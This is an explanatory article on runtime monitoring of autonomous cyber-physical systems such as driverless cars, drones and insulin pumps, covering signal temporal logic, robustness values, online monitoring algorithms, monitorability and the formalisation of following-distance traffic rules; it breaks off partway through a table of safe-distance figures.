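# Runtime monitoring of autonomous systems against specifications in driverless cars, drones and medical devices

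## What is runtime monitoring against a specification?

Runtime monitoring checks whether a system obeys a written rule by examining what the system actually does. A program or circuit reads the system's measurements and commands, compares them with the rule and reports the result. Engineers use it on ordinary software, computer chips and machines that act in the physical world. Typical rules are that a driverless car keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, a drone stays inside the area where it is allowed to fly, and an insulin pump does not add insulin when the patient's blood glucose is low and falling.

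All three rules are too vague in English for a machine to check. Someone has to decide how many metres of gap are safe at a given speed, where the drone's boundary runs, and which glucose reading counts as low. Once those decisions are made, the rule can be written as a specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a system must or must not do. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, distinguish the specification, which is a piece of text, from the property it describes, which is a set of behaviours. Two differently worded specifications can describe the same property, and an ambiguous English sentence may leave readers unsure which property its author meant.

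The insulin rule has a published version. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, wrote a set of specifications for the artificial pancreas, a system that reads a patient's glucose from a sensor and sets the pump's insulin dose automatically. Slightly simplified, one of them runs:

*At all times: if glucose is below target, and glucose is falling, and insulin on board is above β, then the command is not "increase insulin".*

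"Insulin on board" means insulin from earlier doses that is still active in the body, and β is a threshold the designers fit to patient data. A predicate is the smallest checkable statement in a specification, such as "glucose is below target" or, in the car's rule, "the gap exceeds 10 metres". Zhou and colleagues wrote the full version of their rule in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about how measured quantities change over time.

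Suppose the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), β is 2 units, and the system records one line every five minutes:

| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Insulin on board (units) | Command | Does the rule hold at this step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 112 | 2.4 | keep | Yes: glucose is above target |
| 02:05 | 104 | 2.3 | keep | Yes: the command is not an increase |
| 02:10 | 97 | 2.2 | increase | No |

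The first four columns form a trace, the time-stamped record of a system's readings, states and commands during one run. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. The verdict can be satisfied, violated or unknown, or a number that gives the margin, called the rule's robustness on that trace. At 02:05 the correct verdict for the whole night is unknown, because a later command could still break the rule. At 02:10 the verdict becomes violated, and it stays violated whatever the pump does afterwards.

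### The monitoring loop

Autonomous machines run in a cycle. Sensors measure the surroundings, computing units turn the measurements into commands, and actuators such as brakes, rotors or a pump carry out the commands. This changes the surroundings, and the sensors measure again. Schirmer's doctoral thesis, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which came out of drone research at the German Aerospace Center, describes how a monitor joins this cycle. The sensors, computing units and actuators each send the monitor events, which are individual observations such as a new GPS position or a motor command. The monitor checks the events so far against the specification and sends its verdict back into the system.

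On a drone, the event might be a position fix 5 metres outside the permitted area. The monitor compares the fix with the boundary and issues the verdict "violated". That verdict can go straight to an actuator, which then moves to a preset position, or to a computing unit that chooses a response.

Making these connections is called instrumentation. Engineers can run extra wires that mirror a signal to the monitor, or add code that publishes events over links the machine already has. Schirmer recommends taking only the signals that the specification needs and changing the host system as little as possible. Instrumentation is easiest when the machine's signals already cross a shared data line, because the monitor can read them there. Engineers also have to choose between raw and processed data. A drone's processed position estimate is usually more convenient than the raw sensor output, but errors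 in the estimate will also affect a monitor that relies on it.

Zhou and colleagues wrap their monitor around the artificial pancreas controller. It receives only the controller's sensor readings and insulin commands, so it needs no access to the controller's internal workings. It checks each command before the pump executes it. An erroneous command takes time to push a patient's glucose into a dangerous range, which leaves time to intervene. The design assumes that the sensor readings are sound and that the monitor's logic is much simpler than the controller's and therefore easier to verify.

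Developers usually generate the monitor from the specification instead of programming it by hand. If they have proved the translation correct, as Schirmer describes, a wrong verdict is more likely to come from the rule or the data than from the monitor's code. Under Leucker and Schallhart's definition, runtime verification only determines whether a run satisfies or violates a property. Handing control to a simpler, trusted function after an alarm is a separate design step, which engineers call run-time assurance.

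### Between testing and formal verification

The research field took its name, runtime verification, from a 2001 workshop that became an annual conference in 2010. Its early work included tools that Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu built at NASA's Ames Research Center to check Java programs by analysing single executions. Some researchers distinguish "verification" from "monitoring", but Bartocci and colleagues note that the community has never agreed on the distinction, and Schirmer uses the words interchangeably.

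Runtime monitoring falls between two older ways of gaining confidence in a system. In one of them, testing, engineers run the system through scenarios they have chosen and check the results against what they expected. Testing takes little effort and uses the real system, but it guarantees nothing about scenarios the engineers didn't choose. A team can stage a hundred cases of another car cutting in, and the next one on the road may still differ from all of them.

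In formal verification, engineers build a mathematical model M of the system and prove that every run of the model satisfies the specification φ. Model checking does this automatically by exploring all the model's possible states. A monitor only checks whether one trace σ satisfies φ. Leucker and Schallhart note that this can be much easier. For rules written as nondeterministic finite automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states), checking one trace is NLOGSPACE-complete, while the comparison that model checking requires is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that can demand far more memory.

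The familiar obstacle to formal verification is that large systems have too many states to explore exhaustively in advance. *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (Sánchez, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) calls this state explosion. The problem is worse for machines in the physical world, because speed, position and glucose vary continuously. The model may also be wrong, and a proof about it applies to the real car only as far as the car behaves like the model.

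Learned components weaken both methods further. A delivery drone, for example, has to recognise a safe place to land. Nobody can write that criterion as an explicit algorithm, so developers generally train a neural network on images. Schirmer observes that machine learning typically offers few or no formal guarantees. Torfah (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds that neural networks are brittle, meaning that a change in the surroundings that the developers did not anticipate can cause faulty behaviour. Almost by definition, the test scenarios omit such a change, and the model probably does too.

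Monitoring avoids part of this difficulty because it can work without a model of the system. The monitor for the insulin rule needs the glucose readings and the commands, but not the algorithm that produced the commands. Monitoring can also support a proof. Suppose engineers have proved that a car will never hit the vehicle ahead if that vehicle brakes no harder than some limit. They can't confirm this assumption in the laboratory because it depends on how other people drive, but a monitor can check it on the road. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring when no precise description of the surroundings exists and a proof has to rest on assumptions about them.

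A monitor checks only the run it observes, so it covers less than a proof does. It may also detect a violation only once the car is already too close. Engineers cannot turn every proof into a monitor, either. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that some properties that engineers can verify in advance are not directly monitorable in operation, and that a monitor's validity depends on how correctly the system converts physical states into observable events. If a proof refers to the true distance to a pedestrian, for example, the monitor must rely on the perception software's estimate of that distance.

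### Operating conditions and random surroundings

Developers make the problem more manageable by restricting the system to the conditions they designed it for, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry from the British standards body BSI, takes its wording from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation, and includes limits on geography and time of day. An ISO vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a driving feature for well-maintained, access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather.

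Safety guidance from the University of York requires a vehicle to detect when the conditions defined in its ODD no longer hold and then to reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimal risk. A monitor could check predicates such as "the road is a freeway" and "visibility exceeds 200 metres", provided the vehicle has sensors that can determine whether they are true.

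Even inside its ODD, a machine encounters events that no one can predict exactly, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a gust hitting a drone as it lands. Engineers call an environment stochastic when they can describe its next state only with probabilities. In Torfah's example, an aircraft is on its landing approach while vehicles move on the ground. The model assigns probabilities to what happens next, and the monitor estimates the risk of a collision from the output of the aircraft's perception software.

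### When and where the monitor runs

Online monitoring checks the trace as readings arrive. The monitor has to process events in order, within the memory and time available on board, and it may have to wait for later readings before giving a final verdict. But its verdict can still influence what the machine does, so an online monitor on the insulin pump can stop the 02:10 command.

Offline monitoring checks a complete log after the run has ended. The analysis can go through the log several times, in either direction, on a computer with ample memory, and there is time to identify which part of a long specification failed. Offline monitoring cannot prevent failures in that run, but it is useful for debugging, investigating accidents and improving the next version of the software.

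Regulators of driverless cars have begun to require records that would suit this kind of analysis. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to monitor and report performance in service and to fit a data storage system, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Under the draft described in the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers would have to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the findings to refine their hazard analysis. Monitoring in the regulatory sense is broader than checking a trace against a formal specification, but the stored data could supply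 the traces.

An online monitor can run inside or outside the system it checks. A monitor inside the system shares its clock, communicates with little delay and has direct access to internal data such as processor load and free memory. But the two can fail together, since a crash of the host computer may stop the monitor, and a faulty monitor may disrupt the host. Running the monitor outside isolates such failures, but gives it less data and requires engineers to synchronise its clock with the system's. NASA chose to separate Safeguard, a safety system for drones, from the system it monitors. Schirmer describes it as an independent component that can trigger the end of a flight when the drone breaches its geographical limits.

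### Three places where uncertainty enters

Suppose the pump's monitor raises the alarm at 02:10, but a later review shows that the patient was never in danger. The glucose sensor may have read too low, the glucose level may have been about to start rising on its own, or β may have been wrong for this patient. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, calls uncertainty a central theme of the field. There can be uncertainty about what the system senses, what will happen next and what the rule should require, and better sensors would help only with the first.

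Sensing errors include more than inaccurate measurements. Ferguson and Logan (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover mission sometimes arrive out of order. They also describe drones whose dropped telemetry produces spurious readings, so engineers have to adjust the monitors by hand. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), the safety rule concerns distances, velocities and clearances, but the monitor receives only images and has to infer those quantities. Its verdict that the car's gap satisfies the rule therefore depends on an estimate of that gap.

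Even with perfect sensors, the future would be uncertain, because a trace ends at the present and the rule usually covers the rest of the run too. A drone that has stayed well inside its boundary has obeyed the rule so far, but whether it will do so for the whole flight depends on wind, battery and future commands. The monitor can report "unknown" or use a forecast, which may be wrong.

The rule can also be in doubt, and data about the run cannot settle that. A protocol for a trial of automated insulin delivery in children and adolescents, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin delivery*, contains two thresholds for "low". Both are defensible, and a monitor could check either one flawlessly. The automated system's safety rules suspend insulin when the sensor reads 4.3 millimoles per litre (77 mg/dL) or less, or when glucose is falling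 rapidly. The pump's own low-glucose feature starts with a threshold of 3.9 (70 mg/dL), which can later range from 2.8 to 5.0. A steady reading of 4.1 would therefore stop the insulin under the system's rule but leave it running under the pump's initial setting.

A glucose reading has a unit and a scale, but many newer machines act on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and no number in an embedding stands for "distance to the cyclist". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes writing formal specifications over such learned representations as an open challenge. It proposes specifying behaviour directly on the embeddings, but two embeddings that are close together may still represent situations that a safety rule needs to distinguish.

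## How does a monitor reach a verdict?

Many rules contain words about time, such as "always" and "within 2 seconds". To make these words precise, engineers usually write the rules in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for the order and timing of events. The basic one is linear temporal logic (LTL), which treats a run as a sequence of steps. At each step, every basic statement is either true or false. "Always p" means that p is true at this step and every later one. "Eventually p" means that p is true now or at some later step, and "next p" means that p is true at the following step. "p until q" means that q is true now or at some later step, and that p is true at every step until then.

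In LTL, the rule "always (obstacle → eventually braking)" requires the car to brake at some point after each obstacle appears. The arrow means "if ..., then ...". A car that brakes ten minutes later still obeys the rule, because LTL deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time bounds, so an engineer can require braking within 2 seconds. But MTL's basic statements are only true or false, while a car's sensors produce numbers. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced STL, the language of the insulin rule, in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. STL keeps the time bounds and adds predicates about continuously varying quantities.

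### Signal temporal logic

Every STL formula is built from predicates of the form f(x) > 0, where x is the set of readings at one moment and f converts them to a single number. For example, "the gap exceeds 10 metres" becomes gap − 10 > 0. Engineers combine predicates using "not", "and" and "or", and add the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time window [a, b] measured from the present. Common symbols are □ or G for "always", ◇ or F for "eventually" and U for "until".

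A simple rule for a driverless car is:

*always[0,3] (gap > 10)*

Read aloud, this is "for the next 3 seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres". A rule of the form "whenever A, then B within 2 seconds" puts one temporal operator inside another:

*always[0,60] (gap < 10 → eventually[0,2] (gap > 12))*

"Throughout the next minute, whenever the gap is below 10 metres, it exceeds 12 metres at some moment in the following 2 seconds." "Until" is useful when some weaker condition has to hold during the recovery:

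*(gap > 5) until[0,3] (gap > 12)*

"Within 3 seconds the gap exceeds 12 metres, and it stays above 5 metres until it does."

The order of nested operators matters and is easy to misread. In a later journal article, Maler and Nickovic describe a rule for how a signal must settle after a trigger. Its absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300. The settling part is written *eventually[0,600] always[0,300] (|x| < 1)*. If an engineer swapped the two operators, with their intervals, the rule would accept a signal whose absolute value drops below 1 only for an instant, 400 time units after the trigger.

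### Truth and robustness

STL formulas have two kinds of meaning. One assigns true or false to a trace. The other assigns a robustness value, written ρ. Im, Choi and Cho (2024), in *Model Predictive Control with Variational Autoencoders for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give both sets of definitions, which work from the inside of a formula outwards:

| Formula | True at time t if | Robustness at time t |
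|---|---|---|
| gap > 10 | the gap at t exceeds 10 | gap(t) − 10 |
| not φ | φ is false at t | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | both are true at t | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at t | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| always[a,b] φ | φ is true at every moment from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ) over those moments |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ is true at some moment from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ) over those moments |
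| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ is true at some moment t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ is true from t to t′ | for each t′, take the smaller of ρ(ψ) at t′ and the minimum of ρ(φ) from t to t′; then take the maximum over all t′ |

Authors differ on small points, such as whether φ must still hold at the very moment when ψ comes true.

If a car records the gap once a second and the readings are 14, 12, 11 and 13 metres, the margins for *always[0,3] (gap > 10)* are 4, 2, 1 and 3 metres. The minimum is 1, so the trace satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1 metre. For the "until" rule, if the readings are 9, 11, 13 and 12 metres, the gap first exceeds 12 metres at the third reading, by 1 metre. Before then, it stays at least 4 metres above the 5-metre floor. The smaller of these two margins is 1 metre, and no other choice of t′ gives a larger result, so the robustness is again 1 metre.

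Fainekos and Pappas (2009) introduced such a margin for temporal logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. They plot two signals that satisfy the rule "if the value drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other comes so close to violating it that a little random noise is enough to break the rule. They therefore define a signal's robustness degree as the largest disturbance it can tolerate before its verdict changes. Donzé and Maler (2010) define the corresponding quantitative semantics for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

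Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* lists two guarantees that robustness provides. Its sign gives the true-or-false verdict, and any signal that differs from the measured one by less than the size of the robustness value has the same verdict. In the example, every reading could be wrong by any amount less than 1 metre and the car would still have kept its distance. Papers differ in how they treat a robustness of exactly 0.

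Fainekos and Pappas prove that the calculation with minimums and maximums never overstates the tolerance, but it can understate it. For example, every possible reading satisfies the rule "the gap is above 10 metres or below 12 metres", so the tolerance is unlimited, yet at a reading of 11 metres the calculation yields only 1 metre.

Four readings in 3 seconds don't directly show that the gap stayed above 10 metres between readings. Fainekos and Pappas use robustness to address this. They show that the verdict also holds for the continuous signal if the signal cannot stray from its samples by as much as the robustness value and the samples are dense enough for the rule's time bounds. For a car with 1 metre of robustness, this requires a limit on how quickly the gap can change, and there is no such limit if another car can cut in between two readings.

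### Verdicts on unfinished runs

An online monitor has only the beginning of the trace. In *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) define its verdict as "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" if some satisfy it and others violate it.

A monitor cannot check every way a signal might continue, because there are infinitely many. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) describes a monitor that instead replaces each missing reading with the range of values it could take. It then applies the usual minimums and maximums to both ends of each range, which gives a robustness interval containing every value the final robustness could still have. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole interval is above zero and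 "violated" if the whole interval is below zero.

For *always[0,3] (gap > 10)*, the gap cannot be less than 0 metres, so no margin can be below −10:

| Time | Gap (m) | Margin (m) | Possible final robustness (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 | 4 | −10 to 4 | unknown |
| 1 s | 12 | 2 | −10 to 2 | unknown |
| 2 s | 11 | 1 | −10 to 1 | unknown |
| 3 s | 13 | 3 | exactly 1 | satisfied |

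After two readings the final value can be at most 2 metres, since the minimum can only stay the same or fall. If the third reading had been 9 metres, the interval would have become −10 to −1. Because the whole interval would then be negative, the monitor could report a violation at 2 seconds without waiting for the last reading.

The example also shows that one bad reading is enough to violate an "always" rule, but the monitor can confirm the rule only when the window closes. One good reading satisfies an "eventually" rule, which is violated only if the window closes without one.

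The "whenever A, then B" rule combines the two. Suppose the readings at 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds are 14, 9, 11 and 13 metres. At 1 second the gap is below 10 metres, so the car has until 3 seconds to get above 12. The formula A → B is shorthand for "not A, or B", so its robustness at 1 second is the larger of gap − 10, which is −1, and the highest value of gap − 12 within the 2-second window. In that window, gap − 12 is −3, then −1, then +1. The robustness is therefore +1, which means the car met the deadline with 1 metre to spare. If the last reading had been 11 metres, both numbers would have been −1 and the rule for the whole minute would have been violated at 3 seconds. Confirming that the rule held for the whole minute can take up to 62 seconds, because the gap may drop below 10 metres at the end of the minute.

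A monitor's designers can choose how much of this to report. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that offers the main options. In its delayed modes, the monitor waits for every reading the formula could need, then outputs true, false or a robustness value. In its eager mode, it outputs true or false as soon as the readings settle the question. The monitor can also output a robustness interval after every reading. A delayed verdict would usually be useless for an emergency brake. With the 9-metre reading above, the eager monitor raises the alarm one second earlier than the delayed one, and the difference grows for rules with longer windows.

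The insulin rule stayed violated after 02:10, and Bollig proves that every definite verdict of a three-valued LTL monitor is permanent in this way. This is because if every continuation of a run satisfies the rule, so does every continuation of a longer piece of the same run, and the same holds for violations. Only an "unknown" verdict can change, and for some rules it never does.

### Rules that no finite run can settle

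*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example of a rule for which the correct verdict is "unknown" however long the run: "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In a robotaxi, the request could be a passenger pressing the stop button, and the grant could be the car stopping. If the car hasn't stopped yet, it may still stop later, so the monitor cannot report a violation. If it has stopped, someone may press the button again and wait forever, so the monitor cannot report that the rule is satisfied either.

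Adding a time limit changes this, as the following comparison shows:

| Rule | Can a finite run violate it? | Can a finite run satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| always p | yes | no |
| eventually p | no | yes |
| always (request → eventually grant) | no | no |
| always (request → grant within 5 s) | yes | no |
| for the next 60 s (request → grant within 5 s) | yes | yes |

A rule such as "always p" is a safety property, meaning that every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. "Eventually p" is a co-safety property, meaning that whenever a run satisfies it, this can be detected after finitely many steps. Bollig calls a rule monitorable if a definite verdict remains possible from every point in every run. A partial run is called an ugly prefix if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict.

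Amara and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a monitor to detect either every violation or every satisfaction of a rule. The rule "eventually p, or always r" is monitorable under Bollig's definition because p could come true at the next step, so a definite verdict is always still possible. It fails the stricter definition because some violations and some satisfactions can't be detected from any finite observation. If p never comes true, the rule is violated if r has failed and satisfied if r holds forever, but a monitor can't confirm either outcome because p could still come true later. A safety engineer would probably prefer the stricter definition, since a monitor that may miss violations forever is of little use as an alarm.

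Amara and colleagues found a test for MTL that only requires counting negations. A monitor can detect all violations if every "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations, and all satisfactions if every one is inside an even number. "Always p" is short for "not eventually not p", and "eventually" is a special case of "until", so the "until" is inside one negation and violations are detectable. In the request-and-grant rule, the outer "always" puts one "until" inside an odd number of negations, but the "until" in the inner "eventually" is inside an even number, so neither guarantee applies. "Until" operators with a time limit don't affect the test, however deeply they are nested.

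Maler thinks monitoring can do without such open-ended promises and should use rules with deadlines. This seems right for cars and pumps, because a stop that comes "eventually" may come too late. Another option is to use rules about the past, such as "whenever the door opens, the car has been stationary for the last 2 seconds", which a monitor can check without waiting for future data. *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors of this type, which store a small state for each part of the formula and update it at every step. Engineers can also use stream-based languages such as RTLola, in which they write equations over incoming data.

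A third approach changes what counts as a verdict. Tabuada and Neider's robust LTL (rLTL) has five degrees of truth instead of two. For "always stable", they are, from best to worst:

1. the drone is always stable;
2. it is unstable only finitely often;
3. it is stable infinitely often and also unstable infinitely often;
4. it is stable at some point, but only finitely often;
5. it is never stable.

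*From LTL to rLTL monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2022) presents monitors for this logic. In its example, bad weather makes a drone's take-off shaky, but the drone then flies steadily. An LTL monitor reports a violation during take-off and nothing more for the rest of the mission. An rLTL monitor rules out only the best of the five degrees during take-off, and also rules out the worst once the drone is flying steadily.

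Mascle and colleagues returned to a set of formulas from an earlier LTL monitoring experiment. Of these, 44% were not monitorable in LTL, but all were monitorable in rLTL. The gain in information is limited, because no finite flight can show whether the drone will stay stable forever or will keep wobbling now and then. The monitor therefore still cannot distinguish between the second and third degrees. Mascle and colleagues also show that some formulas are monitorable in LTL but not in rLTL. "Robust" in rLTL refers to the pattern of failures over time, whereas in STL it refers to the distance from failure.

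### The online algorithm and its cost

The simplest online monitor would recalculate the whole formula after each reading. This wastes time, because most of the minimums and maximums haven't changed, and the monitor must store every reading in the formula's time range. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid the repeated work by storing intermediate results in a tree. For the rule *always[0,60] (gap < 10 → eventually[0,2] (gap > 12))*, the top node is "always". The next node down is "or", because "A → B" means "not A, or B". One branch leads through "not" to the predicate gap < 10, and the other leads through "eventually" to gap > 12.

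Each node has a list of robustness intervals, one for each moment that matters to it. The range of these moments is the node's time horizon. For gap < 10 it is 0 to 60 seconds. For gap > 12 it is 0 to 62 seconds, since the 2-second window adds to the minute. When a new reading arrives, the algorithm does the following:

1. At each predicate whose horizon includes the current time, it replaces the range of possible values with the exact margin.
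2. At "not", it reverses the signs. At "or", it takes the larger value at each moment, separately for the lower and upper ends of the intervals.
3. At "eventually", it takes the maximum over a window that slides along the list, and at "always" the minimum.
4. It moves up to the next node only if the list below has changed.

Finding the sliding maximum would be slow if the monitor searched the entire window each time, so Deshmukh and colleagues use a method by Daniel Lemire that stores only the readings that could still become the maximum. If the gap readings in a window are 9, 11 and 13 metres, the monitor can discard the 9 and the 11 because they are smaller than 13 and will leave the window sooner.

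Memory use depends on the time horizon divided by the sampling step. At ten readings a second, a 62-second horizon covers about 620 readings, and at a hundred readings a second, about 6,200. Rules without an end can need less memory. Deshmukh and colleagues show that if the car's rule applies for the whole trip instead of one minute, the monitor can compress everything older than 2 seconds into a single number, the worst value so far. It then stores only that number and about 20 recent entries, however long the trip.

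For some formulas, the monitor needs no stored information. With "always, eventually (gap > 10)", the value it computes is the margin of the latest reading. This takes almost no memory or computation, but the value describes only the run so far. Thomsen and colleagues leave unbounded operators out of their library because a delayed monitor would never output a verdict, and the robustness interval would often remain as wide as it was at the start. They recommend a sufficiently large time limit instead.

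Two different delays affect when a verdict arrives. The first is the wait for readings, which follows from the formula. A faster processor cannot shorten the 2 seconds that the car has to restore its gap. The second is computing time, which Thomsen and colleagues measured on an Apple laptop with a test signal sampled once a second. One test formula nested a 100-second "eventually" inside a 1,000-second "always", and another was an "until" with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

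| Output | Nested formula, microseconds per reading | "Until" formula, microseconds per reading |
|---|---|---|
| True or false, delayed | 0.29 | 3.7 |
| True or false, as early as possible | 0.27 | 1.1 |
| Robustness value, delayed | 0.29 | 4.4 |
| Robustness interval | 469 | 2,730 |

Early true-or-false verdicts therefore take little computation. Robustness intervals require over a thousand times as much, mainly because Lemire's shortcut helps much less when intervals overlap. On the nested formula, the monitor stored 3 values on average for true-or-false verdicts, 105 for robustness values and 1,111 for intervals.

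Even 2,730 microseconds (under 3 milliseconds) is no problem at one reading per second. Faster sampling requires more computation, because there are more readings to process and each window contains more of them. For intervals, Thomsen and colleagues found that the time per reading grew in proportion to the window length for "always" and with its square for "until". The processor in a drone or a pump is also likely to be slower than a new laptop's. An engineer who needs only an alarm has good reason to choose the early true-or-false mode.

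Online checking can also save time during development. Deshmukh and colleagues monitored simulations of industrial car models and stopped each run as soon as the verdict was certain. Some of these simulations took hours. In most of their experiments, stopping early cut simulation time by 10 to 20%, and the monitor added less than 1%.

### Limits of the robustness value

Robustness is a minimum or maximum over many moments, so a single moment usually decides it. Maler points out that a signal with one short spike gets the same robustness as a signal that stays near its worst value for a long time. If the minimum allowed gap is 10 metres, a car whose gap drops to 11 metres for a tenth of a second has a robustness of 1 metre, and so does a car that follows at 11 metres for an hour.

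During a run, a monitor that reports a robustness interval can fail to show what happens after a violation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the rule that a vehicle's speed must stay below 10 for 100 time units. The speed crosses the limit at time 20 and peaks at 15 at time 30, when the upper end of the interval reaches −5. The vehicle is back under the limit at time 35 but breaks it again between 40 and 45. The monitor's output stays at −5 from time 30 onwards, so a driver watching it would see neither the recovery nor the second violation.

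This is because the verdict, by definition, concerns the whole window, and nothing can undo the first violation. Some earlier tools restart the monitor after each episode, which reveals new violations but not gradual improvement. Zhang and colleagues instead compute, at each instant, how far the current reading is from contributing to a violation. In the speed example, that value recovers when the vehicle slows down. They found no large increase in monitoring time in their experiments.

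The size of a robustness value is also hard to interpret when a rule combines quantities with different units. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) considers a rule that a car's speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds or its engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute (rpm) at some moment within 30 seconds. If the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000 rpm, the margins are 45 and −1,700. "Or" takes the larger margin, so the robustness is 45, even though the two margins are in different units. The verdict is still correct because the sign doesn't depend on the units, but *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) states that such a value has no direct physical meaning.

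The mixture also misleads software that searches for failures by seeking ever lower robustness. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the scale problem and gives the example of a rule that whenever the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm, the speed must exceed 20. At 3,900 rpm and a speed of 0, the robustness is the larger of the two margins, 100 and −20. Raising the speed from 0 to 19 does not change it. The usual remedy is to rescale every quantity by its normal operating range before comparing margins. The result then depends on the ranges the engineer picks, so two teams could compute different margins for the same trace and rule.

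Finally, a margin in metres gives little information about timing. Suppose the gap has to exceed 12 metres within 2 seconds. Readings taken every second are 9, 11 and 16 metres in one run, and 9, 13 and 13 in another. The first run has the larger margin, 4 metres against 1, but it exceeds 12 metres only at the last reading. A one-second delay would make it break the rule, while the second run would still comply. Donzé and Maler made an early attempt to define robustness in time, according to *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022).

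Reporting both margins doesn't fully solve the problem, because a signal may tolerate a given error in position or a given delay but not both together, as Schön and Lindemann (2026) show in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*. In the second run, a delay of one second leaves 13 metres as the only reading above the limit, and the margin in space is still 1 metre, but in other runs, using up the tolerance for delay leaves less room for measurement error. Schön and Lindemann compute all the combinations of error and delay that a signal can withstand, and they tested the method on a simulated F-16 flight and on Waymo's driving data. The exact set generally takes a lot of computation, so their monitoring algorithms compute a conservative estimate of it.

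## Can traffic law be turned into rules a monitor can check?

Some traffic laws are easy to convert. A speed limit is already a number, and a traffic light is either red or not. But legislators wrote most traffic rules for human drivers, who have some sense of what "sufficient distance" or "impede" means. Before a monitor can check such a rule, someone has to choose numbers that the statute leaves out. The rule on following distance shows how many choices there are and how much they matter.

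### From statute to formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the StVO, requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind the German rules, imposes a similar duty, but Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out that it does not clearly define how large a safe distance is.

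Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe a procedure for converting such text into LTL. The formaliser splits the rule into a premise (when it applies) and a conclusion (what the driver must then do), looks for exceptions elsewhere in the law, and adds "and this exception does not apply" to the premise for each one. Every rule then has the form *always (premise → conclusion)*. For following distance they use no premise at all, which leaves:

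*always (the gap to the vehicle ahead is safe)*

The German text says that drivers must keep this distance "as a rule", which suggests exceptions, but this formula has none. The formula still contains the word "safe".

To replace that word with numbers, suppose that both cars brake with the same constant deceleration a. The front car travels v_front²/(2a) before it stops. The rear car first continues at its old speed for the reaction time t, covering v_rear × t, and then needs another v_rear²/(2a) to stop. It avoids a collision if the gap at the start was larger than the difference between the two totals:

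*safe distance = v_rear × t + v_rear²/(2a) − v_front²/(2a)*

If the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the front car at 25, with a reaction time of 1 second and both cars braking at 8 m/s², the safe distance is 30 + 56.3 − 39.1, or about 47 metres. A monitor can then check "safe" as the predicate "gap − safe distance > 0", and a car following at 50 metres has a robustness of about 3 metres.

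The law supplies none of the numbers except the speeds, which the car has to measure, with errors that shift the threshold further. For the same two cars, other defensible choices give quite different distances:

| Reaction time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 47 m |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| 2 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 77 m |
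| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 64 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 66 m |

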